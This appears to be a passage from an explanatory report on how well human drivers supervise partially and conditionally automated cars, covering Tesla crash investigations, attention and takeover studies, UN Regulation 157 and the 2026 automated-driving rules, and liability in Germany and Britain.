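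NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for a system as permissive as Autopilot. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. Tesla had already recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to update their software. According to Teslarati, the update strengthened warnings and suspended Autopilot's steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the update worked, because some updated cars had crashed and its own early tests had raised concerns.

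Two further investigations concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that Tesla owners also use on city streets:

- **Poor visibility, opened in October 2024.** NHTSA began with four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. In March 2026 it raised the case to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall, covering 3.2 million vehicles. By then it was looking at nine crashes, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. NHTSA found that FSD did not recognise the poor visibility, or warned drivers only just before impact. Tesla said a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes, and conceded that it might have underreported the total.
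- **Traffic violations, opened in October 2025.** Owners and others had reported cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. By December, NHTSA was investigating 62 complaints, and it later gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to respond, as reported by Ott, in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. This case covered 2.9 million vehicles.

*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported further deaths, based on partly redacted NHTSA filings. However, NHTSA closed an investigation into Teslas that braked suddenly for no apparent reason, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but added that this did not rule out a defect.

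These investigations show that drivers miss failures they had time to catch, but not how often this happens. Reuters' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* counts nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes since 2016, with about two dozen deaths. Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles the systems drove. If 13 fatal crashes occurred over one billion miles of Autopilot, the rate would be 1.3 per 100 million miles, slightly above the overall American figure of about one death per 100 million. If the same 13 crashes occurred over ten billion miles, the rate would be 0.13 per 100 million.

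The crash counts could also be too low or too high. Tesla may not learn of every crash, but NHTSA excluded 81 of the 956 crashes because they were unrelated to Autopilot or it was not fully engaged. Owners also don't file reports when the system prevents a crash.

### Two crashes that are hard to classify

Raffi Krikorian used to run Uber's self-driving car division, where his team trained drivers to intervene when the software made a mistake. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, Krikorian (2026) describes how his Tesla hit a wall while he was supervising FSD. He had used it for three years, at first only on motorways and then on local roads. On a residential street, with his children in the car, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other during a turn, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit the wall. He had a concussion, but the children were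 unhurt.

Krikorian's essay is good evidence of what supervising feels like but poor evidence of what caused the crash. He knew the danger professionally and had his hands on the wheel, but he writes that he had slipped into monitoring instead of steering. His memory is hazy, he relied partly on what his son saw, and he says he doesn't know enough to blame Tesla's technology. He may have reacted too late to a failure, which would count towards f × m, or he may have turned a harmless wobble into a crash, which would count towards a, the harm that supervision itself creates.

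A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 fits the usual story even less well. A Tesla Model 3 left a residential street at more than 70 mph, where the speed limit was 30 mph, and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. FSD was engaged, but the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). Tesla's head of AI said the pedal was still down after the impact, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The driver told police he had passed out. His phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

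This driver overrode the software, which is different from a complacent supervisor doing too little. If he was unconscious with his foot on the pedal, he might well have crashed in any car, and automation had little to do with it. If he was trying to hurry the software along, or mistook one pedal for the other, his intervention caused the crash. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause, although some headlines said it had found the driver at fault. The crash would still appear in any list of fatal crashes with FSD engaged, which is another reason not to read such lists as counts of software failures.

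### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla's own figures look far better. In the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology in use, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune gives a rate of about one per 963,000 miles for Teslas without it. These rates equal 0.16 and 1.04 crashes per million miles, compared with about 1.9 nationally in the NHTSA figures cited earlier. Cars using Autopilot therefore appear 12 times as safe as the average car.

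Much of this advantage comes from comparing different things. Interstates carried 26% of American miles in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes, according to figures Cicchino cites, so their crash rate per mile is about 38% of the average. Tesla has also generally counted only crashes serious enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, while the national total includes every crash the police recorded. One difference works against Tesla, because the national total counts a collision between two cars once, although it is a crash for both of them.

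The table applies these corrections one after another. The last two rest on assumed values, so the results are only illustrative.

| National figure, after each correction | Crashes per million miles | Autopilot's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All police-reported crashes | 1.9 | 12 times |
| Interstates only | 0.73 | 4.6 times |
| Counting every vehicle involved (1.8 per crash) | 1.3 | 8.4 times |
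| Counting only vehicles whose airbags deploy (1 in 5) | 0.26 | 1.7 times |

The remaining advantage could come from the age of the cars and their drivers. Teslas are newer than the average car and have emergency braking, which roughly halved rear-end crashes in Cicchino's study. Teenagers crash more than other drivers and presumably drive few Teslas. But people also use FSD on city streets, and the larger the share of Tesla's miles driven there, the more the interstate correction understates Tesla's advantage.

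Comparing Teslas with other Teslas is fairer, since the cars, the owners and the definition of a crash are much the same. On this comparison, the crash rate without Autopilot is 6.6 times the rate with it. Crash rates are about 3.2 times as high on other roads as on interstates. So even if drivers used Autopilot only on interstates and drove without it only on other roads, road type would not explain the whole gap. The crash rate without Autopilot would still be about twice as high. Some of that remaining difference may be a real benefit, but even on the same road, drivers probably use Autopilot more in light traffic and good weather, and take over for roadworks. Goodall (2024), as summarised by Cicchino, adjusted Tesla's earlier figures for motorway driving and concluded that crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

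Tesla knows when its system is on, which Cicchino did not, but its totals aren't adjusted for differences between drivers, as her results are. Her study does not rule out substantial harm, but Tesla's figures make a very large increase in crashes hard to believe. If Autopilot doubled the risk on any given road, road type, traffic and weather would together have to make the miles driven with it about 13 times as safe as the rest to produce the gap Tesla reports. This argument depends on Tesla counting its crashes properly, and it applies to crashes in general, not specifically to fatal ones. Tesla could settle much of the question by publishing its crashes and miles for each type of road, with the system on and off.

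## Can a supervising driver be kept attentive?

Lowering m, the share of failures that the driver misses, would make a partially automated car safer without improving its software. A manufacturer could try to do this by leaving the driver more of the work or by checking that the driver is watching. Both approaches change how drivers behave, but keeping their eyes on the road has proved easier than making them act on what they see.

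### Leaving the person part of the work

Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. They varied how much control the person kept, and then the system failed. People with poor situation awareness, or grasp of what was happening around them, took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Awareness was better at intermediate levels of control than when the program did everything. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people who only watch take in information passively.

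Even under "full automation" in this experiment, a person had to take over when the program failed, so it was not full autonomy. A Level 2 car would rank near the top of Endsley's scale, since it chooses and makes the steering movements itself. The result therefore supports giving drivers more to do than current systems give them.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) supports the same conclusion. In its weapons experiments, a computer found and identified targets while the pilot decided whether to fire, and pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation. But in Endsley and David Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which used a different control task, situation awareness tended to be higher with more automation and had almost no relation to recovery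 from failures.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments of this kind. They ranked the conditions in each from least to most automated and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. More automation was associated with better routine performance (0.51) but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

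They found no middle level of automation that gave the benefits without worsening performance after a breakdown. Performance appeared to suffer most when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, where the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. However, that figure seems to come from only two experiments, and it is based on rankings, which show which condition was worse but not by how much. Most of the participants were also students.

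In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same pattern among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Crews tested a pressure relief system by following procedures manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation coped no worse and scored higher on a measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

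Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure, because the valve broke while the computer support kept working. Working support may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also objected that the awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings mattered, when a crew can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

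The two sides also disagree about how well simple experiments can predict complicated work. Jamieson and Skraaning argued earlier that complex systems are essentially unpredictable, so designers should develop principles by observing them. Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis included few real operators in realistic settings.

The objection about the valve seems the most important for cars. In San Antonio, the stopped Honda was the hazard, and the driver had to catch the software's failure to respond to it. The nuclear experiment is closer to a car that reliably holds its lane while its driver deals with an unrelated problem, and in that case automation could easily help.

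### Two pictures of drivers on the road

Field studies of drivers also seem to contradict each other. Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT recorded people using Tesla's Autopilot and reported in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) that the drivers maintained "functional vigilance". They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" that challenged the driver. *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, gives a slightly lower total and reports that drivers anticipated 90.6% of the situations and responded promptly in another 4.5%. None of the responses was slow, and no driver missed a problem. The other 4.9% did not fit these categories.

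The cars covered 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8%) on Autopilot. Drivers using Autopilot met a tricky situation every 13 miles, or roughly every quarter of an hour. This version of Autopilot may have failed too often to put its drivers in what Koopman and Osyk call the valley of degraded supervision.

The sample also makes misses hard to find, because it consists of moments when Autopilot disengaged. If a driver missed a failure and nothing happened, Autopilot would usually have stayed on, so the sample would not include the event. It probably would include a missed failure that caused a crash, but crashes are rare. At the crash rate for manual driving, about 2 per million miles, the chance of seeing no crashes in 112,500 miles would be 80%. Even at five times that rate, the chance of seeing none would be about one in three.

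The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* accused Fridman of bias towards Tesla, but the study's sampling problem would be the same whoever had done the work.

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) recorded how often drivers handled electronics or took their hands off the wheel during ordinary driving. Twenty volunteers drove either a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control or a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds lane centring.

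When the volunteers first received the cars, they were about as engaged with automation as without it, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using Pilot Assist as at the start. Reagan told The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) that they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. People seldom let go of the wheel when nothing else is steering, so even a twelvefold increase could mean their hands were off it for only a small share of the time.

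In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) continued this work over further four-week trials. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a comparison of how 29 volunteers behaved on highways in a 2017 Volvo S90 with and without the automation. It concludes that not all drivers paid the close attention they were supposed to.

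Fridman's and Reagan's results could both be right. A driver can use a phone on an empty straight, which Reagan's study would count, and still look up before a difficult junction, which Fridman's would count. Reagan's study also followed people from their first day with the car, so it could show a habit forming. Neither study measured m, since neither recorded how often drivers missed failures they had no reason to expect. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that, in the wider literature, some studies report many more glances away from the road with partial automation and others do not.

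### Hitting an object in plain view

Researchers can measure misses directly by staging a failure on a closed track. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues did this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) with 106 Volvo employees. Each supervised a car that steered itself while following another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). After half an hour, the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a car-shaped balloon or a bag of rubbish about 60 metres ahead. The driver had roughly three seconds to avoid the object, which had also been briefly visible several seconds earlier.

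The researchers added more safeguards from one experiment to the next:

| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Drivers who hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief and general | None | None: the car braked by itself |
| 2 | 16 | Written manual on the car's limits | Eyes on road | 5 |
| 3, first group | 30 | Classroom training with examples | Eyes on road | 7 |
| 3, second group | 30 | Classroom training with examples | Eyes on road and hands on wheel | 9 |

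Without reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at least once. One looked away for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. For the median driver, the share of off-road glances lasting more than two seconds fell from 11.3% to 7.0%. The second experiment also had better instructions, so the reminders may not account for all of the improvement.

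Yet 21 of the 76 drivers in the last two experiments (28%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 39%) hit the object while looking at it. Drivers with their hands on the wheel did no better than the others, and classroom training made no clear difference.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used the videos to study what these drivers did and when. A third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked. Afterwards, 95% of them said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them about its limits. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the car would handle the situation, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. But drivers rated their trust after the event, so those who crashed may have reported high trust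 to explain the crash.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest how expecting the car to brake could delay a driver's response. An object grows larger in the driver's view as the car approaches. Someone driving by hand responds when it grows more than expected. Someone who expects the car to brake waits through more of this growth, because it should stop once the car brakes. By the time it clearly hasn't stopped, the car may be too close to avoid the object.

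Victor's experiments probably make drivers look worse than they would be in traffic. Hitting a balloon or a bag was unlikely to hurt anyone, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. The experiments also had no group driving by hand, so they cannot show how many crashes automation added.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compares the two in a simulator. It reports little evidence that automation delayed drivers' first look at a hazard, but with automation they began to steer or brake later, with less time left before a collision. When driving manually, most of them acted before the hazard had fully developed. In another simulator study, Louw (2016) used fog and extra tasks to draw 75 Level 2 drivers out of the loop to different degrees. The groups differed in where they looked first, but the differences disappeared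 within a second, and no group crashed significantly more than another.

### What gaze monitoring can achieve

Driver monitoring usually uses a camera to estimate where the driver is looking. Suppose drivers look at the road for a share g of the time, and a share k of those who are looking still fail to act. If drivers who are looking away miss every failure, the miss rate is

m = (1 − g) + g × k

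With k at 28%, as on Victor's track, raising g from 80% to 100% would cut m from 42% to 28%. That is a worthwhile reduction of a third, but better gaze monitoring could not lower m any further. The value of k would vary with the type of failure. An obstacle that appears three seconds ahead is demanding, but more time doesn't always help. In Victor's second experiment, the car also drifted slowly into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did not correct it, although the car took at least eight seconds to steer itself back.

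A camera would be more useful against the kind of lapse that preceded the 2018 Tesla crash in Mountain View, where the driver had a game open on his phone. Its usefulness depends on how long a driver can look away before getting a reminder. In Victor's second experiment, drivers got one after a single glance away of 3.4 seconds. At 70 km/h a car travels 66 metres in that time, farther than the distance at which the obstacle appeared. A driver who glanced away just as the car in front swerved could have hit the obstacle before any reminder came. A shorter threshold would catch more of these glances but would also interrupt drivers for harmless ones.

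Cameras could also detect patterns in a driver's behavior over a whole trip. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the previous half-hour. Other warning signs were a slow response to reminders and an unusually steady gaze at the road ahead, which a simple camera would register as attention. Researchers identified these patterns after the crashes, in a small group, so manufacturers would need to test them on other drivers before basing alerts on them.

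### Alerts, lockouts and drivers who learn the timing

If a driver ignores the first alert, most monitoring systems escalate. General Motors' Super Cruise eventually stops the car and contacts a representative, on the assumption that the driver is asleep, drunk or ill (Hackaday, *Firmware Hints That Tesla’s Driver Camera Is Watching*, 2020). Other systems lock the driver out of the automation for a while, which gives drivers who want to use it a reason to watch the road.

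But drivers adapt to alerts. In a month-long study, 14 people with no experience of partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. They learned to respond to alerts faster, so fewer alerts escalated in the second half of the month. They also learned the alert sequence well enough to know when they could do other things. A manufacturer that counted only escalated alerts would see an improvement, even if its drivers had just become better at timing their distractions.

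Some drivers evade the checks. Hackaday refers to high-profile cases in which Tesla owners fooled the sensors that detect hands on the wheel. A camera is harder to fool with a weight or a hand resting on the wheel, but it can still misclassify a brief glance as attention, as the one in the San Antonio Ford did.

Honest drivers have trouble with wheel sensors too. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and shut the automation off. Another found it "very hard" not to disengage Autopilot by accident while trying to prove their hands were on the wheel. A check meant to lower m could add to a, the harm from supervision, if the driver doesn't notice that the car has stopped steering.

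Requiring hands on the wheel may help in some situations, even though it made no difference in Victor's test-track study. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green that required drivers to hold the wheel as a penalty for ignoring visual reminders. More drivers then intervened successfully when the car silently began to leave its lane. A driver holding the wheel can feel a sudden wrong movement and resist it, but feels no such movement when the car drives straight towards a stopped vehicle.

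These studies measure glances, alerts and staged failures. They show that monitoring changes behaviour, but not how many crashes it prevents in traffic.

### Steering together

Shared control lets the driver keep steering while the system helps. In many cars, turning the wheel switches lane centring off, so a driver who moves over slightly to give a lorry more room has to switch it back on. With shared control, the driver can make the correction and the system keeps assisting, which also removes one opportunity for mode confusion.

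Drivers were more likely to stay alert when they could correct the steering without disengaging the automation, according to IIHS research reported by The Verge Today (2024). IIHS president David Harkey said the results suggested that "small differences in system design" could encourage safer habits. But the evidence came from a survey of owners, who may not describe their attention accurately. Careful drivers may also prefer cars that let them steer.

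Victor and colleagues go further and recommend, based on their experiments, that a car either not rely on its driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers would probably steer more, and trust the system less, if it kept its lane less precisely. That might lower m in the earlier formula, but only by making the machine worse. The change would be worthwhile if the extra errors were harmless wobbles within the lane that reminded the driver to steer without raising the failure rate f. If the car also left its lane more often, that could cancel the benefit of the driver's added attention. Drivers who bought the system so they could relax might also switch it off, although Cicchino's evidence does not clearly show that this would make them less safe.

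de Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology investigated a more radical change, in which the person drives and the computer is the backup. An eye tracker watches for distraction, and the automation takes control only when the driver needs it. The car doesn't announce when the backup is active, which is meant to discourage drivers from relying on it. This resembles automatic emergency braking. But drivers may eventually notice that the car holds its lane whenever they pick up a phone, and then pick it up more often.

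## Does a timed handover to the driver solve the problem?

A Level 3 driver may read or watch a film until the system issues a transition demand. Someone absorbed in a film might not be driving competently a few seconds after that demand.

Under UN Regulation 171 (EUR-Lex text), which covers Level 2 systems, drivers may disengage only when using an automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5), because only these systems can manage every situation reasonably expected within their limits.

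A Level 3 driver has some duties even before a takeover request. The SAE definition, reproduced in FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), covers responding to evident vehicle failures as well as to requests, so SAE expects a driver watching a film to notice a burst tyre. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024) explains that SAE also allows Level 3 systems that can drive but can't bring the car to safety when they can't continue, which leaves no backup if the driver misses the request.

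### How long people take

Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to take over. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert used sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Holding a device or looking at another task slowed them down.

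Many of these experiments put a hazard a few seconds ahead, so drivers had to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, instead asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take over with no hazard in sight. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about four and a half seconds, or about six if they had been reading. The slowest may have seen no reason to rush.

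The average response time is a poor guide to setting a handover deadline. If 95 of 100 drivers take four seconds to respond and the other five take 24, the average is five seconds, but one driver in twenty misses a ten-second deadline. Small experiments can't measure the share of drivers who would miss a deadline well. If all 26 people in a study met it, the true share who would miss it could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. Volunteers in a simulator are also awake, sober and expecting something to happen, whereas the drivers most likely to miss a real request to take over are asleep or ill.

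Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the moment when the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button. The driver may not yet know that a lorry is alongside. In a simulator study, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers' steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they resumed control. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Unsteady steering is often harmless on an empty road, but a driver who takes over at roadworks may need to steer precisely at once.

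The drivers who hit the obstacle on Victor's test track had mostly expected the car to act. Level 3 has an advantage over Level 2 here, because a transition demand at least warns the driver that the system is about to stop driving.

*A human factors perspective on how to keep SAE Level 3 conditional automated driving safe* (Gerber, Schroeter and Ho, 2023) describes keeping the driver aware of the situation as a challenge at this level. But a driver who has to stay aware is partly supervising again, and loses much of the freedom that Level 3 offers. The alternative is to give drivers more time to take over when they are less engaged in driving. The British standards body's definition in *Fallback user* (BSI, 2023) is consistent with this approach, since it ties the time available to the activities the driver may do.

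### The rules in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out in detail how a handover must work in automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways. The regulation came into force in January 2021, according to United Nations treaty records, with a speed limit of 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, experts from Japan, Canada and the United States did not support early proposals to raise the limit. The UN's vehicle forum nevertheless adopted a limit of 130 km/h in June 2022, along with rules for lane changes, according to the site's *UN R157* (2022). The change took effect in January 2023.

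A driver can switch the system on only while belted into the driver's seat and available to take over. The system and its data recorder must be working, and the weather must be suitable. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the system must generally issue a transition demand.

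The system judges whether the driver is available by checking for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't confirmed at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the system must issue a transition demand. A driver can read email and still count as available, because availability doesn't require watching the road.

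Under these limits, a driver who falls asleep could count as available for 30 seconds, sleep through 15 seconds of warnings, and then sleep through a transition demand of at least 10 seconds. The car might drive for 55 seconds or more before it began to stop. At 130 km/h it would cover two kilometres in that time, and the system would have to drive safely throughout.

The system must also handle sudden hazards. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. In San Antonio, neither the Ford nor its driver stopped for one. If braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision, the system must perform an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or steering around the danger. It does this without waiting for the driver, and it may suppress driver input that would cause a collision. Suppressing that input reduces *a*, the term in the earlier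 formula for the harm that the person's own interventions cause.

The transition demand is for situations in which the system recognises that it can't continue:

- **Planned events**, such as a motorway exit. The demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing.
- **Unplanned events**, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects them.
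- **Failures** that leave the system unable to meet the regulation. The demand must come immediately.

The system keeps driving in the meantime, unlike the autopilot on Air France 447. The car's built-in displays must stop showing films or email, though the regulation doesn't require this of a phone in the driver's hand. Within four seconds, the alert must escalate and include vibration or another signal the driver can feel. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre and brings itself to a stop. The manoeuvre can't start until ten seconds after the demand, except after a severe failure, when it may start at once.

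The driver can end the demand by taking hold of the wheel, provided the system confirms that they are attentive. The system checks this from the direction of their gaze or head, which doesn't show whether they have understood the traffic. Once the system switches off, emergency braking stays on, but the car must not drop automatically into Level 2 or any other mode that keeps steering or controlling speed. This removes one source of mode confusion.

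### One handover, second by second

Suppose a car approaches roadworks where the lane markings disappear, and its driver is reading. The distances below assume the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows it to aim for.

| Time since the demand | What happens | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Light, with sound or vibration; built-in displays stop the film | 0 m | 0 m |
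| 4 seconds | The alert escalates | 67 m | 144 m |
| 6 seconds | Eriksson and Stanton's median reader takes over | 100 m | 217 m |
| 10 seconds | The car starts braking if nobody has responded | 167 m | 361 m |
| 14 seconds | The slower car stops | 201 m | 473 m |
| 19 seconds | The faster car stops | 201 m | 524 m |

The driver who took 25.7 seconds in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would find the car already stationary at either speed. With this design, a slow response alone leaves the car stopped on a motorway rather than sending it into the roadworks.

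A ten-second handover would not help with an obstacle that appears suddenly. A car at 130 km/h reaches a stationary object 200 metres ahead in five and a half seconds, so the software has to brake. A driver watching a film also can't protect against a hazard that the software never detects.

### Is it safe to stop in the lane?

The regulation requires the car to stop wherever the risk is lowest. That may be the hard shoulder, and any system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach a safer place. But traffic may block the way, the road may have no hard shoulder, or a failure may prevent the car from changing lanes. The car then stops in its own lane with its hazard lights flashing and stays there until someone drives it away.

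If a driver misses a transition demand and the car stops, this is usually tolerable in a traffic jam, because the vehicles behind are moving slowly. It is much worse on a fast motorway. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 160 metres to stop. The stopped car could become the same kind of obstacle as the Honda in San Antonio.

To compare this risk with the risk of a bad takeover, let d be the number of transition demands per million miles, and let m now be the share that drivers miss. Let s be the chance that the stop after a missed demand leads to a crash, and b the chance that a completed takeover does. Finally, let u be the rate of crashes from hazards that the system never recognises. The crash rate is then

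H = u + d × (m × s + (1 − m) × b)

Suppose, for illustration, that the system issues a takeover demand every ten miles, or 100,000 per million miles. If drivers miss 1% of them and one in 10,000 of the resulting stops leads to a crash, missed demands cause 0.1 crashes per million miles. If one completed takeover in 100,000 leads to a crash, completed takeovers cause about 1. Drivers who respond in time but drive badly could therefore do more harm than drivers who don't respond.

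The formula also shows that a handover is worthwhile only if b is smaller than s, meaning that a takeover is less risky than letting the car stop itself. Whether this holds probably varies with the situation. A relaxed handover before a motorway exit should be safer than stopping in a lane, but a handover to a confused driver in dense traffic may not be. The length of the deadline does not affect u.

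### Who is liable?

German and British law both let the person in the driver's seat look away, but they define that person's role differently. Germany's Road Traffic Act treats whoever switches the system on as the driver throughout. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay ready to take over without delay when prompted or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

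Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person who may have to take over a "user-in-charge" and protects them from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The Act grew out of a joint report by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales, which concluded that this person does not need to monitor the car.

| Stage | Germany | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | The driver may look away but must react to obvious signs that the system can't cope | The user-in-charge has immunity for the way the car drives |
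| During the demand | The driver must take over without delay | Immunity lasts until the person takes control or the time allowed runs out |
| After the demand | The driver answers for their own driving, and for a failure to take over | The person has a driver's duties again, even if they haven't touched the wheel |

Compensation works differently from blame. In Germany the vehicle's keeper, usually the owner, is liable for injuries regardless of fault, and the keeper's insurer normally pays. The driver is liable too unless they can show they weren't at fault. In Britain a 2018 Act requires the insurer to compensate people injured by a car that was driving itself, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The British government planned to bring the full scheme of the 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027.

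Both systems can hold drivers responsible before they have taken over. German law doesn't define "without delay" in seconds, so a court might find that a driver was too slow even though the car had not yet begun its minimum risk manoeuvre. In Britain, someone who sleeps through a demand to take over regains a driver's duties when the time runs out, despite being no more able to drive than before. The data recorder that Regulation 157 requires should help establish who was in control and when, but it can't show whether the driver had enough time to understand the road.

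### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew

In early 2026, the two German manufacturers that had put Level 3 on sale dropped it from their flagships. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, and BMW left Personal Pilot L3 out of the revised 7 Series planned for late April.

BMW cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand when it abandoned Level 3, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Neither BMW nor Mercedes blamed drivers who failed to take over. BMW's system cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Someone who spent 50 hours a year in motorway jams and kept the car for five years would have paid €24 for each hour of not having to watch the road. Level 3 also required expensive lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, as electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* notes.

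Mercedes' system worked at up to 95 km/h (59 mph) in Germany. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that the US version cost $2,500 a year and worked only on certain motorways in Nevada and California, by day, in good weather and at up to 40 mph. A Mercedes spokesperson said the company didn't want to sell a system with little benefit for customers and expected a much better one within two or three years.

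Dnistran partly blames regulation for the narrow American limits. But in Europe, UN rules had allowed 130 km/h since January 2023, and both companies were still well below that. The handover problem may have indirectly added to their costs. Because nobody can count on a driver who is reading to respond to a sudden hazard, the car needs sensors and software good enough to handle it alone. This is an inference from the regulation, and neither manufacturer gave it as a reason.

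Both companies now offer Level 2 systems instead. BMW's costs €1,450 in the iX3 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they must keep watching the road. BMW's customers already had to supervise above 60 km/h, so the withdrawal mainly affects what they may do in traffic jams, where the car previously had to cope with an inattentive driver and now relies on the driver to pay attention.

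Other manufacturers have not given up. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would introduce eyes-off driving in 2028, beginning with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ, and Ford announced similar plans for 2028 in January 2026. In December 2025 Chinese regulators approved Level 3 models from Changan and from BAIC's Arcfox brand on designated roads in Chongqing and Beijing.

### The fallback user in the 2026 UN rules

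In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with support from the European Union, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July and gave them six months to object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It will fail if more than a fifth of the parties object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that it was expected to come into force in about a month.

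The new rules distinguish automated features that rely on a fallback user, called ADSF-1, from those that don't, called ADSF-2. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed guidance in April 2026 under which both kinds must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe location that complies with traffic rules when it leaves the conditions the feature was designed for. If regulators follow that reading, a manufacturer couldn't use the presence of a person in the driver's seat to justify a worse stopping place.

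The draft also covers monitoring the user's gaze. Amendments from May 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), specify gaze towards the area relevant to the driving task. In part of one table, they also replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with fallback to a "mitigated risk" condition, which is a more modest description of the result of stopping a car on a motorway.

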